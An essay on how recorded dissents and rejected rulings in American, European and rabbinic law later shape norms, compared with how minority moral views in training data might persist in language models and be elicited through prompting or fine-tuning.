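# Recorded minority opinions as a source of later norm change, in law and in language models

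## Recorded minority opinions and what it means for a view to be latent

In law, a minority opinion is a position recorded alongside the ruling that defeated it. Only some legal traditions keep such opinions, and occasionally a later generation adopts a losing opinion as the rule. A similar question arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which contains both popular and unpopular moral views, and it is not obvious what happens to the unpopular ones.

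The United States Supreme Court publishes its justices' dissenting opinions. In the *Dred Scott* case of the 1850s, the Court held by seven votes to two that the descendants of enslaved Africans could never become American citizens. Justice Benjamin Curtis answered in a signed dissent that Black Americans had been citizens of at least five states at the country's founding, and so were among the people who made the Constitution. Ginsburg (2007), then a justice of the same court, cites his dissent in her lecture *The Role of Dissenting Opinions* as a classic example of what Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day".

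The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes only the result and the majority's reasons. In February 1963 it ruled in *Van Gend en Loos* that a Dutch firm could rely on an article of the Common Market treaty directly before a national court. Much of later European law rests on that ruling. The judges split four to three, as Rasmussen (2014) recounts in *Revolutionizing European law*, but the judgment shows no sign of disagreement. The only document that survives from their deliberations is a memorandum by Alberto Trabucchi, who was on the winning side. Reestman and Claes (2014), in *For History's Sake*, name the three outvoted judges but can only guess at their reasons. They think that two of the three, Charles-Léon Hammes and André Donner, probably agreed with Karl Roemer, the Court's Advocate General (an adviser who gives a public opinion before the judges decide), who had argued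 against the outcome. Roemer's opinion therefore preserved at least one version of the losing argument, but the public record left out the fact that three of the seven judges had rejected the ruling, along with anything they had to add. Only the judges take part in deliberations, which are still confidential, according to *Following a case*, the Court's guide for the public.

### Dissent, precedent and norm change

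A dissent is a minority opinion that a judge publishes after voting against the court's decision. Curtis wrote a dissent, which the three Luxembourg judges were not able to do. A precedent is a decision that courts follow, or at least have to consider, in later cases. A court overrules one of its own precedents when it declares that the precedent is no longer law.

A norm changes when one accepted rule replaces another. Legal norms change on a specific date, when a court overrules a precedent or a legislature votes, but moral norms usually change without one, as a position that few people held becomes what most take for granted. The law may change well before or well after that. Most minority moral views have never lost a case, and are minority views only in the sense that few people in a society hold them. Losing also doesn't make a view wise, since the record contains the opinions of cranks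 and bigots as well as those of Curtis.

### From the losing side to the rule

A losing view has to get through four stages before it can change a norm by way of the record.

1. Recording. Somebody puts the view into a form that others can consult. Permission to publish does not guarantee this. Justice Louis Brandeis suppressed dissents he had already written if the majority softened its opinion, or if he expected the ruling to do little harm, and Ginsburg notes that his unpublished opinions fill a volume. Rabbinic practice differed by type of document. The Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic rulings and disputes edited around 200 CE, keeps lone opinions partly so that a later court may rely on them, as the translation in the Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* has it. A judgment in a civil suit, by contrast, went out in the court's name and did not say which judge had taken which side, according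 to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule*.

2. Survival. The record lasts and stays within reach. These can come apart: the Luxembourg court keeps archives of its cases, but when Reestman and Claes wrote, no rule said when they would open or even what they held.

3. Retrieval. Someone finds the view later and brings it to bear on a live question.

4. Adoption. A court, a legislature or a community makes the view its own rule.

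Retrieval is the hardest stage to show, though it is the easiest to assume. A society may adopt a position that an old dissent defended even if nobody has read the dissent, so agreement between the two does not show that one influenced the other. To credit the dissent, a historian needs a citation, a quotation, or an argument traceable to it. Retrieval is harder to show in language models, because readers usually cannot tell from a model's output which documents it learned a view from.

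### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Together they turn a stretch of text into a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

A language model first learns from a body of text called the training corpus. For the leading models, this contains an immense number of examples from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers clean the corpus by filtering out duplicates and harmful content and trying to improve the balance of topics and sources. A minority view can therefore be lost before training begins if the filters remove the texts that express it.

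The next step is pre-training, in which the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns probabilities to what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which has learned only to predict its corpus. A base model has no single manner of answering. It will tend to continue whichever document it is given the first lines of, whether a butchers' trade circular or an animal-rights pamphlet.

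Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out what the ideal result of such training looks like:

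q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a possible answer, p₀ the base model's probability for that answer and q its probability after training. R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. On this account, post-training reweights what the base model would have produced anyway. As an invented example, suppose a base model suggests a vegan dinner 5 times in 100 and some other dinner 95 times, and the other dinners earn a reward higher by 3β. The odds against the vegan suggestion then go from 19 to 1 to about 380 to 1. The suggestion almost disappears from the model's answers, but its probability is not zero, and a reward favoring it could raise it again. However, the formula describes an ideal end point for each prompt separately. Actual training changes weights that serve every prompt at once, so it may do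 more damage than the formula implies.

There are two ways to change how a finished model behaves, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means changing the text that the model receives before it answers. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the prompt is gone. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompting with worked examples as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training without changing any parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts or answers. It changes the weights, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. Developers fine-tune during post-training, but anyone who can download a model's weights can do it too.

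### The hypothesis

The idea that connects the legal history to the models is that minority moral views in the training corpus remain in the model after post-training, and people can bring them forward later without supplying new text that contains them. In terms of the four stages, the corpus is the recording, post-training is the test of survival, and prompting or fine-tuning is the retrieval.

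Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot predict human writing well without learning to simulate the many kinds of people who write it, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the assistant. If so, the model should still be able to simulate the pamphleteer. They are unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same theory, raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training could make assistants less like the characters in the training data. A heavily post-trained model is therefore a harder test of the hypothesis than a lightly post-trained one.

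A related proposal, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), examines whether base models have a capacity for moral reasoning that researchers can bring out without human supervision. It concerns moral judgement in general, though, and measures success on benchmarks with accepted answers. A method that does well on these benchmarks may be good at finding the common judgement, but that does not help researchers find dissenting ones.

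The condition "without new outside text" excludes cases where the model only restates a view from its prompt, such as when a user pastes in an essay on animal ethics. An instruction that only names the view meets the condition, because the model has to supply the reasons. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because its training examples are text, and enough of them could teach the model a view it never had.

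Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much the examples contributed. Go through the training examples in order and note how badly the current model predicts each answer before it learns from it. Subtract the average error that the finished model still makes on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

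EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

In this sum, θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before example i, θ* for the final weights, ℓ for the error on one example and L_test for the average error on new ones. The total, in bits, is the usable information that has passed from the training data into the weights. When a small amount of information unlocks a broad ability, the ability was probably there already, because teaching a new one should take more information. The measure suits tasks with a right answer. To use it on a moral view, someone would first have to decide which answers are faithful to that view. Donoway and colleagues note that before any training, a latent ability and an absent one can look exactly the same from the outside, and the measure does address this difficulty.

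### Represented, elicitable, default

A model might write a good case for veganism whenever a user asks for one, but never recommend a vegan diet unasked. Whether veganism is "latent" in this model depends on what the word means, so it is better to replace the term with three grades of presence. A view is represented if the model encodes it, elicitable if people can get the model to express it by asking or by light training, and default if the model expresses it unasked. Veganism in this example is represented and elicitable, but not default.

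The grade "represented" concerns the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of hidden knowledge of facts. It pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while internal methods may also use the internal states, usually through a probe, a small classifier trained to read them. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method beats every external one by a clear margin.

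Moral questions have no agreed correct answers to test against, so a test for veganism would need a substitute, such as whether a committed vegan would accept a given statement. The hypothesis would lose support if no probe could separate vegan from non-vegan reasoning on unfamiliar cases and the model also could not tell which of two answers a vegan would give. One failed probe proves little, since a better one might succeed. A successful probe is not conclusive either. If it worked equally well on a model trained without any vegan writing, that model must have put the position together from other material, such as writing about cruelty or diet.

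"Elicitable" needs a limit, because a language model gives almost every string of words some probability above zero, and in that sense any view can be elicited. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only when many answers are sampled, and some require a long series of improbable steps. A related property is steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a stated perspective when told to. A model told to write an essay as a vegan does not do so faithfully if it produces a caricature or drifts back to the majority position partway through.

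When steering fails, the reason matters too. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a model that cannot identify which answer fits the requested perspective from one that can identify it but does not give it. A refusal is compatible with the hypothesis, since light fine-tuning might remove it. Failure to recognise the vegan answer is more damaging to the hypothesis, particularly if the base model could recognise it, because post-training has then destroyed that ability. The most telling experiment would compare two models trained identically, except that vegan writing was removed from one model's corpus. If both needed the same number of fine-tuning examples to argue the vegan case well, the vegan writing had contributed nothing that fine-tuning could recover.

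The hypothesis allows for a model that never recommends veganism unasked. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as long as context can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat if it switches once it learns that the user is vegan. They also count framing as part of the default, including which views an answer mentions at all, so the test should cover more than explicit recommendations. A default that light training cannot move would count against the hypothesis. For example, training on a few dozen vegan answers might change the model's replies about dinner but not its replies about farming, leather and school meals. Or the view might become the default only after developers had added a large body of new vegan text, in which case they would have taught it to the model. Even a successful shift would fall short of adoption in the legal sense, since a developer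 can quickly change a model's default without persuading anyone that eating animals is wrong.

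## Why the Mishnah records rejected rulings, and what became of Beit Shammai's

Hidary (2010) observes in *Dispute for the Sake of Heaven* that rabbinic texts put conflicting opinions side by side, often without indicating which one is binding. Roman and Persian law collections occasionally record disagreements, but none has nearly as many as the Mishnah, according to Yaakov Elman, whom Hidary cites.

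The rabbis also discussed why they recorded rejected rulings. Their discussion is in Eduyot ("Testimonies"), a tractate, or volume, of the Mishnah. Most tractates cover a single subject, but the encyclopedia article *Eduyyot* describes this one as a set of small collections arranged by the names of the sages who handed the rulings down. Many of its disputes are between Beit Shammai and Beit Hillel, two first-century rabbinic schools named after their founders. The halakhah (the binding ruling in Jewish law) usually follows Beit Hillel.

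### Reasons for recording a defeated opinion

Eduyot opens with three disputes between Shammai and Hillel themselves. One is about how much dough a baker can make before having to set some aside for the priests. Shammai put the limit at one kav (a dry measure) of flour, Hillel at two, and the sages at one and a half. The sages also followed neither man in the other two disputes.

Eduyot 1:4 asks why anyone should record the opinions of Shammai and Hillel if they came to nothing. It answers that later generations should learn not to insist on their own opinions, because even the "fathers of the world" did not insist on theirs. On this account, the losing opinions serve as a moral example and have no legal use.

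Eduyot 1:5 deals with the more common case in which one sage disagreed with all the rest. It asks why the Mishnah includes the individual's opinion when the halakhah follows the majority. It answers that a court may come to approve of that opinion and rely on it. It adds that a court cannot annul another court's ruling unless it is greater "in wisdom and in number". A court that is greater in only one of these respects cannot annul the ruling.

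In Eduyot 1:6 Rabbi Judah, a second-century sage (not the Mishnah's editor, who had the same name), asks again why rejected rulings are recorded and gives the opposite answer. He says the record helps people recognise these rulings and refuse to follow them. If a man insists that he received a certain ruling from his teachers, others can tell him that it was the opinion of a particular individual and that it lost. At the time, teachers passed rulings to pupils by word of mouth, so a defeated ruling could go on circulating long after people had forgotten its defeat.

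The Mishnah gives two reasons for recording rejected opinions. One is that later courts may adopt them, and the other is that they need to be marked as rejected. The editors at the Posen Library call these reasons contradictory, and point out that the Mishnah is an open work under the first but a closed one under the second. Popular accounts can give the impression that the Mishnah offers only the first. The Forward's *In the Talmud, God admits he is wrong and laughs*, for example, quotes the scholar Hyam Maccoby, who calls the prospect of later adoption "the reason" that the Mishnah gives.

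The commentary beside the text on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish sources, points out the irony that Rabbi Judah's answer is itself a lone opinion recorded next to the majority's. A later court might one day adopt his answer and stop reviving lone opinions, but only if the majority is right about them. If Rabbi Judah is right, his own answer has been rejected for good, and courts may go on reviving lone opinions.

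### Greater in wisdom and in number

It is not obvious how the two clauses of Eduyot 1:5 fit together, since the first explains why a later court may want the losing opinion and the second protects old rulings from later courts. Translators differ over the word that joins them. The version on Sefaria has "For no court may set aside the decision of another", which makes the rule an explanation of why a recorded opinion is valuable, because overturning a ruling is so hard and the opinion offers a way round. Christine Hayes's translation for the Posen Library has "But a court is not able", which sounds more like a limit on what the later court may do.

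To compare how the commentators understood this, suppose that in the year 100 a court forbids a certain oil, with one sage objecting. In the year 200, a smaller and less learned court thinks the oil should be permitted.

On one reading, the recorded objection makes the later change possible. Sefaria's *Ikar Tosafot Yom Tov on Mishnah Eduyot 1.5*, an abridgement of a seventeenth-century commentary by Yom-Tov Lipmann Heller, explains that if the later court agrees with the individual, it may fix the halakhah accordingly. Sages of the Talmud, the great commentary on the Mishnah, did so in several places even though the majority had disagreed. Without the earlier individual's opinion, they could not have rejected the majority on their own judgement, because of the rule about wisdom and number. On this reading, the court of 200 may permit the oil only because someone objected in 100.

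Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century commentator known as Bartenura, read the passage differently. In his comment, printed with a translation on the study site page *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 5*, the court that "relies" on the individual has already followed his opinion over the majority's. The clause about wisdom and number then protects that ruling from later courts. Once the court of 200 has permitted the oil, a court of 300 cannot return to the old majority view unless it is greater than the court of 200 in wisdom and number. Bartenura takes "wisdom" to mean that the later academy's head is wiser than the earlier one's, and "number" to mean that the later academy has more students.

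Bartenura's reading also removes the contradiction with Rabbi Judah. On *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6*, he explains that Rabbi Judah was asking only about opinions that no court had ever followed, which are the ones that need to be marked as rejected. Bartenura is mainly interested in what happens after a court revives an individual's opinion, but he still has to allow that some court was entitled to adopt it in the first place, so he does not rule out revival.

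For Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, the answer depends on the kind of law. According to his code (Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*), a high court may reverse any law that an earlier high court derived by interpreting scripture, if it finds a better argument. It does not have to be greater than the earlier court, because Deuteronomy 17:9 sends people to the judge of their own age. The rule about wisdom and number applies to decrees, edicts and customs that have spread among the people, even when the original reason for them has disappeared. If the ban on the oil came from interpreting a verse, the high court of 200 can lift it whether or not anyone objected in 100. If it was a decree, the court needs to be greater. And if the earlier court made the decree as a safeguard, to keep people from breaking the Torah, no later court can abolish it once it has spread, although any court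 may suspend it for a time. Maimonides compares such a suspension to a doctor amputating a limb to save the patient.

He also noticed that no high court could outnumber another, since each had seventy-one members. He therefore took "number" to mean the number of sages in the generation who accepted the court's ruling. Heller's abridgement mentions another proposal, that it means a number of years.

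If Maimonides is right about interpretation, a recorded minority opinion was convenient for later judges, but they could have reached the same result without it. This freedom did not last. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century codifier, wrote in a passage cited in Heller's abridgement that after the Mishnah was complete, later sages took it upon themselves not to dispute its sages, and that the same happened again after the Talmud. According to the encyclopedia article *Conflict of Opinion*, the Talmud's own sages could not contradict the Mishnah unless they cited another source from the Mishnah's period in support, although a few of the earliest were exempt. From then on, recorded minority opinions mattered much more, because a sage who wanted a different ruling generally had to find an early authority who had already given it.

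### The Tosefta's version

The Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, covers the same subject. Posen Library's *Tosefta on Biblical and Rabbinic Law* begins with an account of how the collecting started. The sages had gathered at Yavneh, the centre of learning after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE. They feared that people would one day look for a teaching and not find it, so they decided to begin with Hillel and Shammai. In this account, they wanted to save the teachings before they were lost, and the question of what use the rejected opinions had came later.

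The Tosefta gives three reasons why the Mishnah records an individual's view beside the majority's. An unnamed speaker says the individual's view is recorded in order to negate it. Rabbi Judah says it is recorded so that people may rely on it "if the times require it". The sages say it is recorded so that, when somebody repeats a puzzling ruling about purity, others can tell him that he heard the opinion of Rabbi Eliezer.

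In the Mishnah, Rabbi Judah wants rejected opinions recorded to keep them out of use, while the majority wants them recorded so that they remain available. The Tosefta reverses these positions. Perhaps one of the collections has the names wrong, or perhaps Rabbi Judah said different things on different occasions. Either way, the view that a later court could revive a rejected opinion may have been held by only a minority of the rabbis.

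The Tosefta's wording is also narrower. The Mishnah requires only that a court approve of the individual's view, whereas Rabbi Judah's reason in the Tosefta requires that the times call for it. The next passage forbids anyone who has asked one sage for a ruling to ask another, so the record can't have been meant for ordinary people to search for an answer they liked.

Recording an opinion did not protect the person who held it. Eduyot 5:6–7, in Hayes's translation for the Posen Library, tells of Akavia ben Mahalalel and lists the four rulings he held against the majority. His colleagues offered to make him head of the court if he withdrew them. He refused, partly because people would say he had done it to gain power. They banned him, and after his death the court stoned his coffin, though Rabbi Judah insists that this happened to somebody else. On his deathbed, Akavia told his son to give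 up the four rulings. He explained that he had heard them from a majority of his teachers and was bound to stand by them, but his son had heard them from only one man.

### The man who is half slave and half free

Most of the disputes in these collections are about ritual matters such as purity, dough and prayer. One plainly moral dispute, about a man who is half slave and half free, appears twice in the Mishnah, at Eduyot 1:13 and Gittin 4:5. A man could end up in this position when two partners owned him and one freed his share.

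Beit Hillel ruled that the man should work for his master one day and for himself the next. As a division of property, this is fair, since each side gets half of his time.

Beit Shammai answered that the arrangement took care of the master but did nothing for the man. He could not marry a slave woman because he was half free, or a free woman because he was half slave, so he would have to stay single all his life. They argued that the world was made for people to have children in, and quoted Isaiah 45:18, which says God formed the earth to be lived in, not to lie empty. A court should therefore force the master to free him, and the man should write the master a bond for half his value. Beit Hillel changed their minds and taught Beit Shammai's ruling from then on.

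The argument works because marriage, unlike labour, can't be divided by days. Beit Shammai could accept Beit Hillel's valuation of the two shares and still object that a fair split left the man unable to marry lawfully. To answer the obvious objection that the master would lose his property, they gave him a debt in its place. The ruling is generous to one man in an unusual position, but it is not an argument against slavery. A man who was wholly a slave could marry a slave woman, so the reasoning did not apply to him.

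In this case, Beit Shammai's supporters argued for their ruling in person, and Beit Hillel, which usually won, gave in. The editors of the Mishnah recorded the dispute after it was settled, and the defeated opinion they preserved was Beit Hillel's. In terms of the four stages, adoption came before recording, and no retrieval was needed. The case is therefore not an example of a recorded minority opinion being adopted later, though it can look like one because Beit Shammai usually lost.

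The same part of Eduyot lists a few other rulings on which Beit Hillel adopted Beit Shammai's view. One allows a woman who returns from abroad to remarry on her own word that her husband has died, and another lets her collect her marriage settlement. The speeches are so neat that the editors may well have polished or even composed them a century or more after the event. But even an invented dialogue would show that the editors imagined a school changing its mind by listening to an argument face to face.

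### How Beit Hillel's rulings became the law

Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai disagreed over which marriages were lawful and which vessels were pure, yet men from each school married women from the other, and the schools used each other's vessels, according to the texts collected in Sefaria's *Jewish Law and the Politics of Disagreement*. This coexistence ended after the destruction of the Temple, when Beit Shammai's influence all but vanished and Hillel's intellectual heirs at Yavneh took charge of consolidating the law, according to Sefaria's *Beit Shammai*.

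According to the Talmud (Eruvin 13b), the two schools argued for three years over whose rulings should be law, until a voice from heaven announced that the words of both were "the words of the living God", but that the halakhah followed Beit Hillel. The passage explains that Beit Hillel deserved this, even though both were right, because they were agreeable and forbearing, and taught Beit Shammai's opinions as well as their own, even putting Beit Shammai's first. If that is accurate, Beit Shammai's arguments survived partly because Beit Hillel taught them.

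Later scholars have asked what standing an opinion keeps if it is the word of God but not the law. Rosensweig (1992), in *Elu Va-Elu Divre Elokim Hayyim*, sets out several answers. Some give the rejected opinion only a role in teaching. The commentary *Netivot haMishpat* compares the student of halakhah to a diver who brings up worthless stones, learns to tell them from jewels, and does better on the next dive. Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin, a nineteenth-century scholar, thought the opinion's standing depends on how the question was settled. If the rabbis chose a practical rule without resolving the underlying issue, the losing opinion keeps its full standing as Torah. If they settled the issue by conclusive reasoning, the losing opinion no longer has equal standing, though it may still contain a useful idea.

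Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, went further. He wrote that when two sages disagree about what someone else said, one of them must be wrong. When they disagree in their legal reasoning, neither is simply false, because each one's reason is more convincing in different circumstances. This comes closest to a justification for reviving old opinions, since circumstances change. But Rashi was explaining why both sides of a dispute can have value, and he did not apply the idea to Beit Shammai. The Talmud rules in Berakhot 36b that an opinion of Beit Shammai, where Beit Hillel disagrees, "is not a mishnah", meaning that it does not count as a teaching at all. Mayim Achronim's *Will Jewish Law Follow Beit Shammai?* quotes Rashi's comment that there is no doubt about this.

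Beit Shammai and Beit Hillel disagreed about how to recite the Shema, the daily declaration of faith. Deuteronomy tells people to recite it "when you lie down and when you rise". Beit Shammai took this literally and recited it lying down in the evening. Beit Hillel took it to mean the times of day when people lie down and get up, and allowed any posture. In a story in Berakhot 1:3, translated in Sefaria's *Hillel vs Shammai*, Rabbi Tarfon was on a journey and lay down to recite the Shema as Beit Shammai required, which exposed him to bandits. The other sages told him that he would have had only himself to blame if he had been harmed, because he had gone against Beit Hillel. Since Beit Hillel allowed lying down, the sages must have objected to his treating Beit Shammai's opinion as a reason to act.

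An essay from the educational organisation Torah in Motion, which counts some 316 disputes between the schools in the Mishnah, suggests that the rabbis were stricter with Beit Shammai than with a single dissenter because the school was strong. It was almost as large as Beit Hillel, and according to the Talmud, its members were sharper. Relying occasionally on one man's opinion posed little danger, but following a rival school's rulings might have split the Jews into factions, each with its own Torah. This explanation of the rabbis' motives is a modern inference, but it fits the complaint in Sanhedrin 88b that the growing disputes had made the Torah like two Torahs.

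The outcome also shows that the rabbis did not think the cleverer side should win. Hai Gaon, who headed a Babylonian academy around 1000, argued that wisdom should outweigh numbers, and that even one person could prevail over the many. Later generations generally rejected this view, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

### Relying on a lone opinion when times are hard

Other rejected opinions fared better than Beit Shammai's. The clearest examples come from Rabbi Eliezer ben Hyrcanus, who was active around the end of the first century and often dissented alone. In a famous dispute over the purity of an oven, he refused to accept the majority's ruling, and his colleagues placed him under a ban. American legal theorists have since used the story in their own debates.

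About a century later Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi, the editor of the Mishnah, relied on one of Rabbi Eliezer's opinions. When a woman discovered menstrual blood, the sages worried that the flow had begun earlier without her noticing, so they treated certain foods she had touched in the previous twenty-four hours as impure. Rabbi Eliezer held that if she had missed three periods, the impurity began only when she saw the blood. According to Niddah 9b, Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi gave a ruling that followed Rabbi Eliezer, then remembered something and defended the ruling with the words "Rabbi Eliezer is worthy to rely upon in exigent circumstances" (Sefaria translation). Greene (2020) reports that Rashi explains the circumstances as a drought in which food was scarce. Treating food as impure because of a possible earlier flow would have made the shortage worse.

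The sages of the Talmud wanted to know exactly what he had remembered. They reasoned that he could not have remembered that the halakhah was against Rabbi Eliezer, because then he could not have followed Rabbi Eliezer even in an emergency. They concluded that nobody had yet fixed the halakhah either way. He had instead remembered that Rabbi Eliezer had several opponents, not just one. Normally that would have decided the matter against Rabbi Eliezer, but in a drought it did not.

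So the Talmud distinguishes an opinion that is merely outnumbered from one that the law has formally ruled out, and lets a judge rely only on the first kind in an emergency. This distinction explains the contrast with Beit Shammai at least as well as the fear of factions does. The heavenly voice had fixed the halakhah for Beit Hillel, and after that even a drought could not have justified following Beit Shammai. The distinction also makes the permission much narrower than Eduyot 1:5 suggests on Heller's reading, where a later court may adopt a lone opinion simply because the court agrees with it. Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi appealed to the emergency only after he had given his ruling, so this is not quite a case of a judge in difficulty searching the record for help.

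A later ruling fits the broader permission better. Bakers owed a portion of their dough to the priests only if the batch was large enough. Rabbi Eliezer held that loaves too small to count on their own should count together if the baker took them out of the oven and put them in one basket. Hadran's *Niddah 8* records that Shmuel, a leading Babylonian sage of the third century, ruled that the halakhah follows Rabbi Eliezer. In the same discussion, the sages treat the basket as an especially good example because no other sage of the Mishnah shared Rabbi Eliezer's view. They add that Shmuel also followed him in four cases about purity. The basket ruling did not respond to an emergency, and it made the law stricter, since more bakers now had to give up a portion.

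Rabbi Eliezer listed four kinds of women whose menstrual impurity is never retroactive: those who have not yet menstruated, pregnant women, nursing women, and old women. His colleague Rabbi Joshua replied that he had heard this only about the first kind, but that the halakhah follows Rabbi Eliezer, according to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Niddah 1.2*. The Babylonian Talmud, in the passage given in Hadran's *Niddah 7*, explains that people followed Rabbi Joshua while Rabbi Eliezer was alive, and that Rabbi Joshua brought Rabbi Eliezer's ruling back into force after his death. The sages had feared that if people followed Rabbi Eliezer on one point during his lifetime, they would follow him on others, and that respect for him would keep anyone from stopping them.

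This supports Torah in Motion's guess about Beit Shammai, because the rabbis themselves admit that they held back a ruling for fear of its author. It is also the closest example in this material of a losing opinion that later became law because circumstances had changed. However, the change took only one man's lifetime, and the person who revived the opinion had known its author and argued with him.

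In this passage, the Talmud calls Rabbi Eliezer "shamuti". Ohr Somayach's *Nidah 2* explains that Rashi took the word to refer to the ban that followed the dispute about the oven. Other medieval commentators took it to mean a follower of Shammai. If they were right, some of the rulings that Shmuel and Rabbi Joshua adopted came from Beit Shammai's side, but entered the law under Rabbi Eliezer's name rather than the school's.

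### Did Beit Shammai's views later prevail?

Several of Beit Shammai's rulings became law, but most of the well-known ones did so while the school still existed. Later generations rarely took up its rejected opinions from the Mishnah.

That is true of the half slave and the other rulings on which Beit Hillel gave way. It is also true of the eighteen decrees, which Beit Shammai pushed through on a single day. These restrictions include rules against eating bread and cheese made by non-Jews, and observant Jews still keep some of them. According to Mayim Achronim, the Jerusalem Talmud compares the day to the making of the golden calf, and a sixteenth-century law code mentions a fast that used to commemorate it. Beit Shammai won at once, apparently by intimidation, and the decrees stayed in force, so they are not an example of rejected rulings that were later revived.

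At least one of Beit Shammai's recorded but rejected rulings later became law. During the autumn festival of Sukkot, Jews eat in a temporary booth. Beit Shammai held that the booth must have room for the diner's head, most of his body and his table, while Beit Hillel did not insist on the table. In Sukkah 3a a later sage, Rav Shmuel bar Rav Yitzhak, rules that the table must fit. A colleague asks whether he is following Beit Shammai, and he replies, in effect, "Who else?" Later codes kept his ruling, so Torah in Motion puts it too strongly when it states that no later court may rely on the school. The case shows that the exclusion had exceptions, but a rule about the size of a booth is far from enough to show that Beit Shammai's moral views were ahead of their time.

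There is also a tradition that the halakhah will switch to Beit Shammai when the Messiah comes. Believers often attribute it to Isaac Luria, the sixteenth-century mystic of Safed, but Mayim Achronim, a blog on Jewish texts, found no source for it in his available writings, or in the Mishnah, the Talmud, the Zohar or the medieval authorities. Luria's student Samuel de Uçeda wrote only that Jews will always study both schools.

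The earliest clear statement the blog found is by Shimshon Bloch, who died in 1737. He wrote that Beit Shammai stands on a higher level than Beit Hillel, so the halakhah will follow Beit Shammai at the time of redemption, but he named no source. Shalom Buzaglo, a Moroccan mystic of the same century, made the same prediction and attributed it to Luria. Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of the Chabad movement, then spread the idea widely. He too credited Luria, but the text he cited was Buzaglo's. The attribution to Luria therefore depends on Buzaglo alone, though he may have had access to a text that has since disappeared.

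Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, a contemporary of Buzaglo, disagreed. He wrote that the decision in favour of Beit Hillel will stand for ever, and that it is more pious to follow Beit Hillel's lenient rulings than Beit Shammai's strict ones. Mayim Achronim sides with Luzzatto. One writer's search may have missed an older source, but even if the tradition did go back to Luria, it would not support the claim that Beit Shammai's views prevailed, because those who believe in it are still waiting for the change.

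## How Harlan's dissent in Plessy v. Ferguson came back into use

Beit Shammai's rejected rulings mostly stayed rejected, but the best-known American story about a losing opinion ends with the losing side winning. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote, alone on the Supreme Court, that racial segregation on trains was unconstitutional. In 1954 the Court ruled against segregation in public schools, though its opinion doesn't mention Harlan's dissent and reaches its result by a different route. The usual account is that the Court had finally accepted his arguments, and History Matters' *Plessy v. Ferguson*, a teaching edition of the dissent, is worded almost that way.

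### The law, the arrest and the decision

In 1890 Louisiana passed a law requiring railways to carry white and Black passengers in "equal but separate" accommodation. Black residents of New Orleans wanted to challenge it in court, so in 1892 they arranged for the police to arrest Homer Plessy when he refused to move to the car for "colored passengers". The case is named after Plessy and the judge who first ruled against him.

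Plessy's lawyers relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted just after the Civil War, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court upheld the Louisiana law by seven votes to one, with one justice taking no part. Justice Henry Billings Brown wrote for the majority that separate facilities satisfied the amendment if they were equal. The law set the same penalty for white and Black passengers who sat in the wrong car. Brown added that if Black people took the law as a mark of inferiority, the idea was their own (Hutchison, 2015, *The Harlan Renaissance*).

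### What Harlan argued

Harlan said everyone knew the law was meant to keep Black people out of railway cars that white people used. He noted that Louisiana's railways had not been separating white passengers from one another. He called the word "equal" a "thin disguise" for the law's purpose, and he thought the law really meant that Black citizens were too degraded to sit beside white ones.

He also asked where such a power would end. If a state could separate the races on trains, it could make them walk on opposite sides of the street or sit on opposite sides of a courtroom, or it could separate Protestants from Catholics. Louisiana's side had answered that courts would strike down such laws as unreasonable. Harlan replied that judges should decide only whether a state has the power to pass a law, not whether the law is reasonable. He thought the amendments adopted after the Civil War had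 taken away the state's power to pass the Louisiana law.

The Court's earlier rulings supported Harlan's position. It had already held that a state could not keep Black men off juries because of their race, yet in Plessy it allowed a state to stop them from sitting in a railway carriage with white people they could sit beside in a jury box.

In the most famous paragraph of his dissent, Harlan wrote that American law recognises no ruling class: "There is no caste here. Our Constitution is color-blind". He added that the law takes no account of a man's surroundings or colour in matters of civil rights.

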